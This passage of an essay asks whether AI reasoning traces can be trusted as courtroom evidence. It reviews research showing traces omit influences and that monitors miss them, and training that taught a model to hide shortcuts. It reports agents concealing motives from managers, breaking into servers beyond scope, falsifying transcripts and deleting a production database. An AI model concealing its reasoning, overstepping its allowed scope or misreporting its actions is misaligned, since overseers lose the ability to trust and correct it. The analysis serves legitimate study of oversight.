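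DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and his definition of an acknowledgement was broader. Even on the same traces, one Qwen model scored 68.3% when another AI model judged whether the answer depended on the hint, and 98.9% under a method that first searched for telltale phrases. Opposing experts could therefore quote very different rates for the same model without either miscalculating.

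*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues from experiments on small and mid-sized models that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is a reasonable defence of a trace as an account of the steps a model took, but it helps a court less if the omitted factor is the one in dispute. For example, a loan officer's file can accurately record every step of a calculation and still omit that he disliked the applicant.

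### Monitors, instructions and casual remarks

OpenAI researchers led by Melody Guan tested whether a monitor could draw correct conclusions from a trace. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three types of test. In one, the researchers changed something in the prompt or environment and checked whether a monitor could find evidence of the change's influence. In another, they checked whether a monitor could find a valid route to a correct answer. In the last, they checked whether it could detect behaviour such as cheating on an impossible coding task. They also compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions or the whole transcript.

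*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reports a fairly encouraging overall result, with the models scoring roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across the tests. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor that gets 87% of each right scores about 0.76.

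Duzan and Cooper Stickland suspected that such results depend on how researchers induce the behaviour. Many tests tell a model to do something and hide it, and that instruction tends to appear in the trace. Duzan and Cooper Stickland gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the same irrelevant details either in an instruction to act on them secretly or in a passing remark. The table shows how often a monitor detected the influence, as a share of changed answers or of significant rating shifts.

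| Task | Secret instruction | Passing remark or pattern | The same, plus a prompt to stay on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as an airline | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions with a pattern in the example answers | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

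The last column shows what happened when the researchers added an instruction a careful company might write, such as a request to focus on price and timing and set background remarks aside. In the airline-type choices, the remarks still changed answers almost as often, but the traces mentioned them much less. For job applicants, detection fell from 46% to 9%. A company that gave its hiring agent such an instruction might later produce impeccable traces and believe them, even though irrelevant details still affected the ratings.

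Litigation more often involves a passing remark than a secret instruction. An employee sent the fund's agent the tip, but nobody told the agent to use it and conceal it. Given these figures, the trace might well have left out the tip even if it was decisive. However, detection rates differed too much between the airline and software tasks for any single rate to represent traces in general.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

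On hard tasks a model has to write out some of its reasoning, which should make it harder to leave out the important part.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this by making the hint difficult to use. According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland, when using the hint required multi-step arithmetic, it no longer influenced any answer without appearing in the trace. When Emmons and colleagues told models to evade a monitor, the models succeeded only with detailed advice or repeated attempts.

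Duzan and Cooper Stickland ran a similar test on the everyday choices, but made the model infer the key fact from a chain of statements. In a simplified example, the prompt said that one company operated an airline under licence, that a second handled its bags and that a regulator had fined the second for withholding overtime pay, instead of stating that the airline's parent company had broken wage laws. The real chains were longer, with the links scattered through the prompt. The monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%, so it still missed about half the cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 6% to 76%. Most models needed written reasoning for chains of six links, while the two strongest Claude models needed it only at 15. If that trend continues, more capable models will be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

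In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that a model may need written reasoning to reach an answer but can take a particular factor into account without it. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, the records of thyroid patients and asked it to choose among ten diagnoses. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Among correct diagnoses that met this test, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and a clinical entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Almost none of the traces included either factor as a reason.

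To check whether these details had affected the answer separately from the reasoning, the researchers added each one only after the reasoning was complete. The patient's sex then had 7% of its full effect, and the clinical entry had 14%. Most of the influence had therefore come through the reasoning, even though the written trace didn't show it. The researchers suspect that a factor will appear reliably in the trace only if the model must devote many consecutive steps to it, but they have not yet shown this.

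For the July intrusion, this suggests that an agent's notes on how it got into Hugging Face are likely to be more reliable than its explanation of why it continued, leaving aside the few transcripts that agents had falsified. Breaking into a company's servers takes a long series of dependent steps, so the agents probably had to write out their technical plans, but deciding to continue despite being out of scope may have needed no written reasoning.

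### What a mention and a silence are worth

The fund's case shows how traces can be useful even with an omission rate of 75%. Suppose that, before anyone reads the trace, there is a 20% chance that the tip drove the purchase. When a tip is the real reason, the trace gives it as the reason 25% of the time, the rate Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose also that when a tip is not the real reason, the trace still gives it as the reason 1% of the time.

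Of 1,000 such purchases, the tip causes 200, and 50 of those have traces that cite it. Of the other 800, 8 have traces that cite the tip anyway. A citation therefore raises the probability that the tip caused the purchase from 20% to about 86% (50 of 58). Of the 942 traces that don't cite the tip, 150 belong to purchases it caused, so the lack of a citation lowers the probability only to about 16%.

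An 86% probability would satisfy the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", but the remaining chance of error, about one in seven, is far too high for a criminal conviction without other evidence. A trace that doesn't mention the tip would barely help the fund's case, though its lawyers would naturally present it as proof that the tip played no part.

| Trace cites the tip when it was the reason | Trace cites it when it was not | Probability after a citation | Probability after silence |
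|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 86% | 16% |
| 75% | 1% | 95% | 6% |
| 25% | 10% | 38% | 17% |

The value of a citation depends heavily on how often citations are false, as the bottom row shows, and the hint experiments provide little information about that. Bürger and colleagues point out that their method generally cannot identify cases in which a factor had no influence. A model would therefore get a perfect score if it named every fact in the prompt as a reason.

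Bürger and colleagues saw models frequently restate all of a patient's details at the start of a trace and then not use some of them. They therefore counted a detail only if the model used it in its reasoning. A court should also distinguish between information that a model restates and information that it uses. "We have received news of a merger" appears in a trace because the news was in the inbox, whereas "buy now, before the merger is announced" connects the news to the trade.

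### Rerunning the trade without the tip

The starting probability of 20% was also invented, but the parties could replace it with a better one. They could run the fund's agent 1,000 times with the original inbox and 1,000 times with the tip removed. Suppose that it buys the shares in 740 runs with the tip and 185 without it. Bürger and colleagues use a formula from epidemiology for this kind of comparison:

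(740 − 185) ÷ 740 = 0.75

If the agent buys for unrelated reasons no more often with the tip than without it, the tip influenced at least 75% of the purchases in the runs that included it. The share could be higher, since the tip may also have influenced some purchases that the agent would have made anyway.

Such an experiment counters much of the fund's argument that the agent might have bought the shares regardless. It cannot show whether the tip influenced the one purchase in the lawsuit, so Bürger and colleagues make claims only about groups of responses. The trace, however, comes from that specific purchase. If the reruns put the probability that the tip influenced it at 75%, a trace that gives the tip as the reason raises that to about 99%, on the same assumed error rates, while a trace that doesn't mention the tip lowers it to about 69%. The regulator could then have a respectable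 civil case even without the trace.

### Google's training run and the clean trace

A model's training can change what can be inferred from a trace that doesn't mention a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

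In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Someone reading only the traces from the penalized run would have thought the problem was shrinking while it was getting worse.

Suppose that the model takes a shortcut in 20% of tasks and never mentions one that it didn't take. Before the penalty had its effect, if a trace didn't mention a shortcut, there would be a 2.7% chance that the model had taken one. Afterwards, the chance would be 8.3%, about three times as high. Such a trace would still be evidence that the model hadn't taken a shortcut, but it would be weaker evidence, and a reader couldn't detect the change from the trace itself.

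A developer that offers clean traces in its defence should therefore expect questions about training, and not only about deliberate penalties. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding shorter or more presentable reasoning could also make traces less faithful. They warn that training that rewards only how good the answer looks could do the same, because the same parts of the model produce the reasoning and the answer. A deployer such as the rental company is unlikely to know how the model was trained, so it may offer a clean trace in good faith without being able to explain how much weight the trace deserves as evidence.

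Training that discourages a model from writing about shortcuts does not necessarily make the few mentions that still appear in damaging traces less reliable. They may be more reliable if the penalty has suppressed false mentions as well as true ones. Google's figures cover only omissions, so they do not show how reliable the remaining mentions are.

### From laboratory rates to a real case

Real cases are harder than these experiments suggest. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's tests, the monitor knew which remark to look for, but a lawyer investigating the fund's trade may not know there was a tip. Researchers also know the hint was there and usually count only cases in which the answer changed, whereas the parties to a lawsuit dispute whether anything changed.

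Most of the tests use short questions, whereas an AI agent may work for hours, use tools, read its own notes and receive messages from other agents. Bürger and colleagues tested models with at most 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. Chen and colleagues' figure of 25% comes from a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so it is reasonable to use as an example but a poor basis for a verdict.

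The record may also be a summary instead of the raw trace. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's monitor read summaries for the three Claude models, like those the rental company could have received. A faithfulness rate measured on raw traces does not necessarily apply to summaries, because a summariser can drop the one sentence that mattered.

New model designs may make the older rates obsolete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring, including that written reasoning exists and is necessary for complex tasks. Models that do more of their reasoning without producing text might not meet that condition. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual sequence. The reports do not establish how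 much of its reasoning would be missing from a trace.

A trace is also weaker evidence if lawyers found it by searching through many others. The 1% rate of false citations applied to the trace of one disputed purchase. If a claimant's lawyers search a log of 200,000 traces for incriminating sentences, the same rate could produce up to 2,000 false ones, and the lawyers will choose the most incriminating. The note about the unlisted battery supplier doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the trace of the purchase that led to the fire.

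The best answer to all these difficulties is to test the same model with the same instructions and tools, on tasks close to the one in dispute. This need not be very expensive. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for all their experiments, or $15,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. A large commercial model would cost more to run, but access is likely to be the greater obstacle. The developer may have withdrawn the model, and the renter cannot run it without the developer's help. The rules on expert evidence determine whether a judge would let an expert rely on such a test.

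### The PocketOS confession

The text discussed so far was written before the model acted, but some of the most quotable statements come afterwards. Jer Crane, the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups. In a post reproduced in lifeof_jer's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane recounts that the deletion took a single command and nine seconds. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken.

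The agent wrote the list in answer to a question, after the damage had been done and described in the conversation. It could have produced an accurate list by comparing the rules with the command, whether or not the rules had played any part in its earlier decision. The list therefore does not show that the agent knew the rules and ignored them. Depending on the service, the agent may not even have had access to its earlier reasoning when it wrote the list.

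An investigator could test how much the confession adds by giving the same conversation to a different model and asking it to explain "its" mistake. If that model wrote much the same confession, the original would be a competent review of the incident but no special evidence of what caused the deletion. The wording of the question also matters, because "Why did you ignore the rules?" already tells the agent that it ignored them.

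The confession is still useful as evidence about design. If the list is accurate, the model could recognise the violation when asked, so an automatic check before each destructive command might have prevented it. A trace from just before the command that read "this will delete the live database" would be much stronger evidence of what the agent had registered, because those words could have influenced the deletion, while an explanation written afterwards could not.

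Crane blamed "systemic failures" at the companies involved. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* emphasises that the agent had access to live infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* stresses that the cloud provider's system wiped the backups along with the main database. A claimant could prove both facts without questioning the agent.

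A final message, such as "Order placed, delivery Thursday", also comes after the decision, though nobody has asked for a confession. Using a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The keyword method is crude, and some of those references may have been mere mentions. Even so, the pattern matches the trading experiment, in which the model wrote about the tip in private and then gave its manager a different reason. If the reasoning and the final message conflict, a court will usually have better grounds to trust the reasoning.

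### People's accounts of their own motives

People are not very good at identifying what caused their actions either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. No one volunteered position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. The hint experiments in which the order of the answers contains a hidden pattern are a close equivalent for AI models.

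In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many people didn't notice and explained why they had chosen it. The researchers found very few differences between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices. A sincere and detailed explanation may therefore be no guide to whether the stated reason was the real one, which is a good reason to be careful with the PocketOS confession.

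Courts let people testify about why they acted, and jurors decide whether to believe them. Supporters of using traces can fairly ask why software should meet a higher standard. This comparison defeats the argument that evidence must be faithful before it can have any weight. But it doesn't show that a trace is as reliable as a person's testimony, because nobody has measured the two on the same kinds of decision.

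The safeguards also differ. A witness takes an oath, faces cross-examination and may go to prison for lying, whereas cross-examining a model would only produce more explanations after the event. On the other hand, a model can be run a thousand times on the same situation with the tip removed, which no court can do with a human trader. Jurors also have much more practice doubting people's excuses than machines' explanations, and the fund's jurors would need an expert to tell them that a trace with no mention of the tip proves very little.

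## Obtaining a trace and admitting it in evidence

An expert can explain a trace to jurors only if the text still exists and a judge admits it. The renter may struggle to find the text because the company she is suing may never have held the original trace.

### Who holds the text, and for how long

The easiest trace to get is one in the deployer's own files. *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off*, a 2026 blog post for engineers on tianpan.co, describes a typical logging set-up that saves the full prompt, the documents the agent looked up, its chain of thought, its tool calls and the plans it abandoned. Engineers keep these records because storage costs about three cents a gigabyte and the records help them fix faults. If the rental company logs its purchasing agent this way, the renter can request the file under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure,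 which covers electronic records that a party possesses or controls. Failure-First sees no serious argument for exempting reasoning traces from this process, known as discovery, though a company can still object that the cost is out of proportion to the case.

The file can include the model's raw reasoning if the company runs a downloadable model such as DeepSeek-R1 on its own machines. If the company uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the renter would have to get the raw text from the developer, either by suing it as well or by serving it with a subpoena under Rule 45, which reaches companies outside the lawsuit.

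By then the developer may have deleted the trace. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's guide, warns that AI records may be stored on systems that keep them only briefly by default. In 2025 OpenAI ordinarily deleted the prompts and outputs of its API customers (businesses that connect their own software to its models) within 30 days. If the developer in the battery case treats raw reasoning the same way, the reasoning behind Tuesday's payment was deleted 12 days before the fire. Nobody would have broken a rule, because the duty to preserve evidence begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, and a company outside the dispute generally has no such duty until it receives a subpoena.

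Failure-First suggests that a developer whose models work in safety-critical physical settings should arguably always anticipate litigation. That would amount to a duty to keep every trace indefinitely, which stretches a rule meant for foreseeable disputes.

If the rental company kept an encrypted block, the renter needs the block from that company and the key from the developer. A subpoena normally requires the recipient to hand over only what it already has, so the developer could object that decrypting a customer's file is a service it doesn't have to provide. A judge would have to decide whether the developer controls the text inside the block.

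Claimants suing over the July intrusion have a simpler task, because OpenAI is the defendant and kept the raw text. They could ask for the originals of the passages that Wijk and colleagues had to paraphrase. Getting a complete set may take longer. The investigators went to OpenAI three times, the second time partly to clarify how the company had assembled its datasets and the third to fill gaps in them. OpenAI was cooperating voluntarily, so a claimant facing a reluctant defendant should expect more rounds.

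### The orders over ChatGPT logs

The biggest court dispute over AI logs so far arose from the copyright lawsuits that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI in New York. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered API content as well as consumer chats, so it would have included the output of many AI agents. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) records the two sides' agreement to end this duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed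 from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

The claimants also wanted to read the logs. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised consumer conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied Wang about privacy: a sample of 20 million instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the claimants could do with the logs. She also accepted that conversations containing none of the claimants' articles could be relevant, because they bore on OpenAI's fair use defence.

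In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations later requested sanctions, accusing the company of deleting conversation logs. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge ordered production of a sample of 5 million prompts with their outputs.

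All these orders concern prompts and outputs, and no reported order appears to have dealt with reasoning text. The 20 million conversations probably contain little of it, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model only in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) gives the sample's dates as December 2022 to November 2024. The sample also leaves out business and API customers, who are the most likely to run AI agents.

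The judges' approach is still a useful guide. The renter needs one trace, and perhaps the 60 earlier ones in which the agent paid unlisted suppliers, and no court would find that excessive. To show that the developer's model often ignores written limits, she would need other customers' traces. The obvious request would be a random, anonymised sample, and she would have to explain why she needed it. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable* (2026) notes that Wang refused to make The New York Times produce content from its internal AI tools because she found the request irrelevant and disproportionate.

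### Privilege and trade secrets

A trace from a routine purchase is not a request for legal advice, so attorney-client privilege does not protect it. Privilege might protect a trace from a test that lawyers commissioned. Failure-First points out that this gives companies a reason to run safety tests through their lawyers, and leaves a company that tests openly with more evidence against it. Courts have not readily granted privilege to AI material. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) discusses a February 2026 ruling in which Judge Jed Rakoff held that documents a defendant had made with Claude were not privileged.

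Experts may have to disclose their use of AI. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that in May a federal court ordered a plaintiff to produce the prompts its expert had used to analyse documents, though the district judge then paused the order to consider an objection. If such orders stand, they will be important in cases with large logs, because an expert who has a model search 200,000 traces can get quite different results by asking for "rule-breaking" or for "possible misunderstandings", and the other side will want to know which prompt the expert used.

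Developers are more likely to object that raw reasoning is a trade secret. A competitor could use it to train a rival model, which is one reason developers hide it from customers. But American courts do not generally treat trade secrecy as a complete bar to discovery. Under Rule 26(c), a judge can restrict who sees the material, for example to outside lawyers and experts. Failure-First lists as an open question whether a developer could resist a subpoena for hidden traces on this ground. The objection seems weak for a few hundred words about battery suppliers, which would be of no use to a competitor, and much stronger for a million traces from an unreleased research model.

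Claimants will have more trouble getting training records. They might need these to find out whether a developer had penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, as in Google's experiment. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a ruling in a copyright case over Meta's Llama models. The court let the claimants learn what went into the fine-tuning datasets, but held that producing the raw data would be too burdensome because of its size.

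Material kept confidential during discovery may become public once a party files it in court. Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket request to seal the conversations because OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons. An argument based on the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy statute, also failed. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as guidance on making weapons. A judge could therefore publish the part of a developer's raw reasoning that decided the case, even if the developer had kept it from competitors during discovery.

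### Relevance and unfair prejudice

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

In the earlier trading example, a trace that cited the inside tip was strong evidence that the tip caused the purchase. A trace that did not mention the tip reduced the probability of causation only from 20% to 16%. Both traces are relevant, but the fund would present the second as proof of innocence. A judge could reasonably exclude it because its small evidential value did not justify the risk of misleading the court, or admit it only alongside expert evidence about omissions.

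The battery note raises a different concern. If the renter offers it to show that the operations manager received a warning, jurors need to consider only what the manager read, but they may also treat the note as a confession by the company. If asked, the judge must instruct them under Rule 105 to use the note only for the permitted purpose. Jurors would find the word "Proceeding" hard to forget, however, and trial lawyers have long doubted that such instructions work.

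The renter must also connect the note to the manager with enough evidence for jurors to find that the warning reached her, such as a record that she opened the email. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the federal judge who chairs that committee, gives almost the same example: a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind is relevant only if that person heard it.

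### Hearsay and statements by an opposing party

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion, so most machine output falls outside the rule. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States claimed that agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. The Ninth Circuit held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it.

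On that reasoning, the renter can use the agent's note even to prove that the supplier was missing from the list. Furman's committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Failure-First relies instead on the exception for business records, which assumes that the information came from a person with knowledge. That assumption fits a language model poorly, and the renter needs no exception if the trace isn't hearsay.

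Some text in a trace might still be hearsay. If the agent copied "our batteries passed the fire test" from the supplier's email, the supplier made the assertion, and the rental company could not use it to prove that the batteries had passed. The company would face a similar objection if it had instructed the agent to write "checked against the approved list" before every payment. A judge could treat that line as the company's statement, repeated by software, and a company generally cannot offer its own out-of-court statements in its favour.

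The renter's lawyers might argue that the whole trace is the company's statement. Rule 801(d)(2) lets a party use an opponent's statements against it, including what the opponent's agents and employees said about matters within their jobs. A program cannot be a legal agent under the Restatement, so that argument probably fails. It would succeed if the manager had forwarded the note with the comment "Agreed, we'll sort this out next month", because the rule also covers statements a party has adopted.

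Without such a comment, the argument hardly affects whether the judge admits the trace. A judge who thinks that software cannot make statements will admit it because it isn't hearsay, and a judge who thinks that software can speak for the company will admit it as the company's own words. The second view helps the renter mainly in rhetoric, because her lawyer could tell jurors that the company wrote the sentence.

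Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes changing the definition of hearsay to include AI statements and using the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Bellin is worried about witnesses without expertise, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. His proposal suits that case well but suits traces less well, because one of the exceptions admits a speaker's statement of a current intention or plan. To apply that exception to "Proceeding", a judge would first have to decide whether the purchasing agent had an intention, which may be what the renter wants the trace to prove.

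### Authentication and expert evidence

Rule 901 requires enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party offering it claims. An engineer could easily show that the rental company's log contains the text the developer's service returned on Tuesday morning. But if the renter claims that the text is the model's raw reasoning and it turns out to be a summary, she will have trouble meeting that requirement. Rule 1002 also normally requires a party who wants to prove a document's content to produce the original, and a summary is not the original of the raw text. Rule 1004 allows other evidence of the content if the original is lost or no court process can obtain it, as long as the party offering the substitute did not destroy the original in bad faith, so the developer's routine deletion need not prevent the renter from using the summary.

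Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate computer records by showing that the process that made them "produces an accurate result", and Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing. The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule mixes up authenticity and reliability. The two are easy to confuse in a trace, because a logging system can accurately save every word even when those words give a false reason for a payment.

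The log itself is sometimes wrong too. In the July intrusion, the agents that falsified transcripts made a transcript show one command while they ran another. A defendant cannot get a log excluded just by arguing that logs can be falsified. Furman's committee cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which the Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of a demonstration that text messages are easy to fake, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. A party that can point to tampering in a particular transcript has a serious argument. The best answer to that argument is a matching record that the agent could not reach, such as Hugging Face's own server logs or the rental company's bank statement.

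Since 2023, the text of Rule 702 has required the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Rerunning the fund's trades with and without the tip should meet that standard if the expert uses the right model, because the method is simple and the other side can repeat it. An opinion that a particular trace is faithful is much less likely to meet it, because different scoring methods can give very different results for the same traces. A sensible judge might let the expert present the reruns and explain how often traces leave things out, but not testify to the agent's real motive.

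### Proposed Rule 707

A party can try to avoid Rule 702 by not calling an expert. The renter could ask an office manager to read the trace aloud, and no current rule clearly prohibits this.

Proposed Rule 707 would partly close this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces the version published in August 2025. That version applied "where machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness" and where Rule 702 would cover the same evidence if it came from a witness. It would have required the judge to find that the output met Rule 702's four requirements, but it exempted the output of "basic scientific instruments."

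According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The Justice Department opposed the rule. Some critics feared it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert, but Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Furman reports that most commenters found the phrase "machine-generated" too broad.

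The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence, which it defined as systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". The party offering the output would have to establish that it:

- will help the jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

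This would ordinarily require an expert, though a court could accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The other side would also be entitled to reasonable notice.

The committee did not put the redraft forward. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the Standing Committee, which supervises the committee, sent the proposal back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

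Even if it took effect, the rule, read literally, would let a party offer a trace as the agent's explanation of itself without an expert, though this is the use of traces that most needs one. The rule covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it. "The chance of a fire is about 1 in 500" would qualify, because that is an engineer's kind of claim. But a clerk needs no expertise to say "Not on the approved list" or to explain his own reasons for a payment, so the rule would not cover a trace that does either. Jurors are more likely to be misled by a trace offered as the agent's explanation of itself than by the fire estimate.

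The committee's draft commentary is useful whether or not a rule is adopted. It suggests that judges ask what records a system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. It also recommends that judges consider instructing jurors not to assume that output is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

### The EU's disclosure rules and log duties

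Claimants in most EU countries have traditionally had far less access to an opponent's documents than American claimants. The 2024 Product Liability Directive improves this access for injured individuals. It treats software as a product, imposes liability without fault, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective. Failure-First concludes that a manufacturer must either produce its traces or accept the presumption. That is broadly right, but the defendant can rebut the presumption,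 and the claimant still has to prove her injury and, in most cases, what caused it. A developer that had already deleted a trace in the ordinary course of business could also reasonably answer that it no longer has the trace to disclose.

Claimants may get more help from another part of Article 10, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court must then presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. A claimant could cite the faithfulness experiments to argue that nobody can establish from the trace why the agent acted. That argument could help a European claimant win without proof of motive, although the same experiments weaken a trace as proof of motive in an American court.

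If the fire had happened in Lyon, the renter could use these rules against the battery's manufacturer and, with more difficulty, against the developer of the purchasing agent. The rules would not normally apply to the rental company, which made neither product.

The EU's AI Act addresses the earlier problem of whether any log exists. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to record events automatically. The companies that supply these systems and the deployers that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That would cover the six weeks between the payment and the fire, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include buying spare parts. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August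 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 12 doesn't mention reasoning traces, and Failure-First describes whether they count as automatically generated logs as an open question. The logs are meant partly to identify situations in which a system may present a risk. A trace would serve that purpose, but a company could argue that a plain record of tool calls does too. A deployer that receives only summaries of the trace does not control the raw text, so it cannot have a duty to keep that text.

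### The UK's presumption about computers

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors once had to prove this, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. The Post Office then prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches over shortfalls reported by its faulty Horizon accounting software. Defendants could rarely rebut the presumption because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence of faults. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the rule for criminal cases.

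A defendant facing an AI agent's trace would be in a similar position, since the developer holds the model, the raw text and the training records. The presumption might reasonably cover the logging system that saved the trace, but it should not extend to the trace's contents, because a language model can work as its developer intended and still write a false account of why it made a payment.

### What a court would need before relying on a trace

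A party needs the least supporting evidence to prove that a manager was warned, and the most to prove why the agent acted.

| Supporting evidence | To prove that a manager was warned | To prove why the agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The version she received | The raw trace, with the instructions and messages the model had read |
| Integrity | Proof that the message arrived unaltered | Proof that neither the agent nor anyone else changed the log |
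| Surrounding actions | Her reply and her later decisions | Tool calls, checked against outside records such as a bank's |
| Reruns | None | The same model and tools, with the suspected cause present and then removed |
| Expert on faithfulness | None | Error rates for that model on similar tasks |

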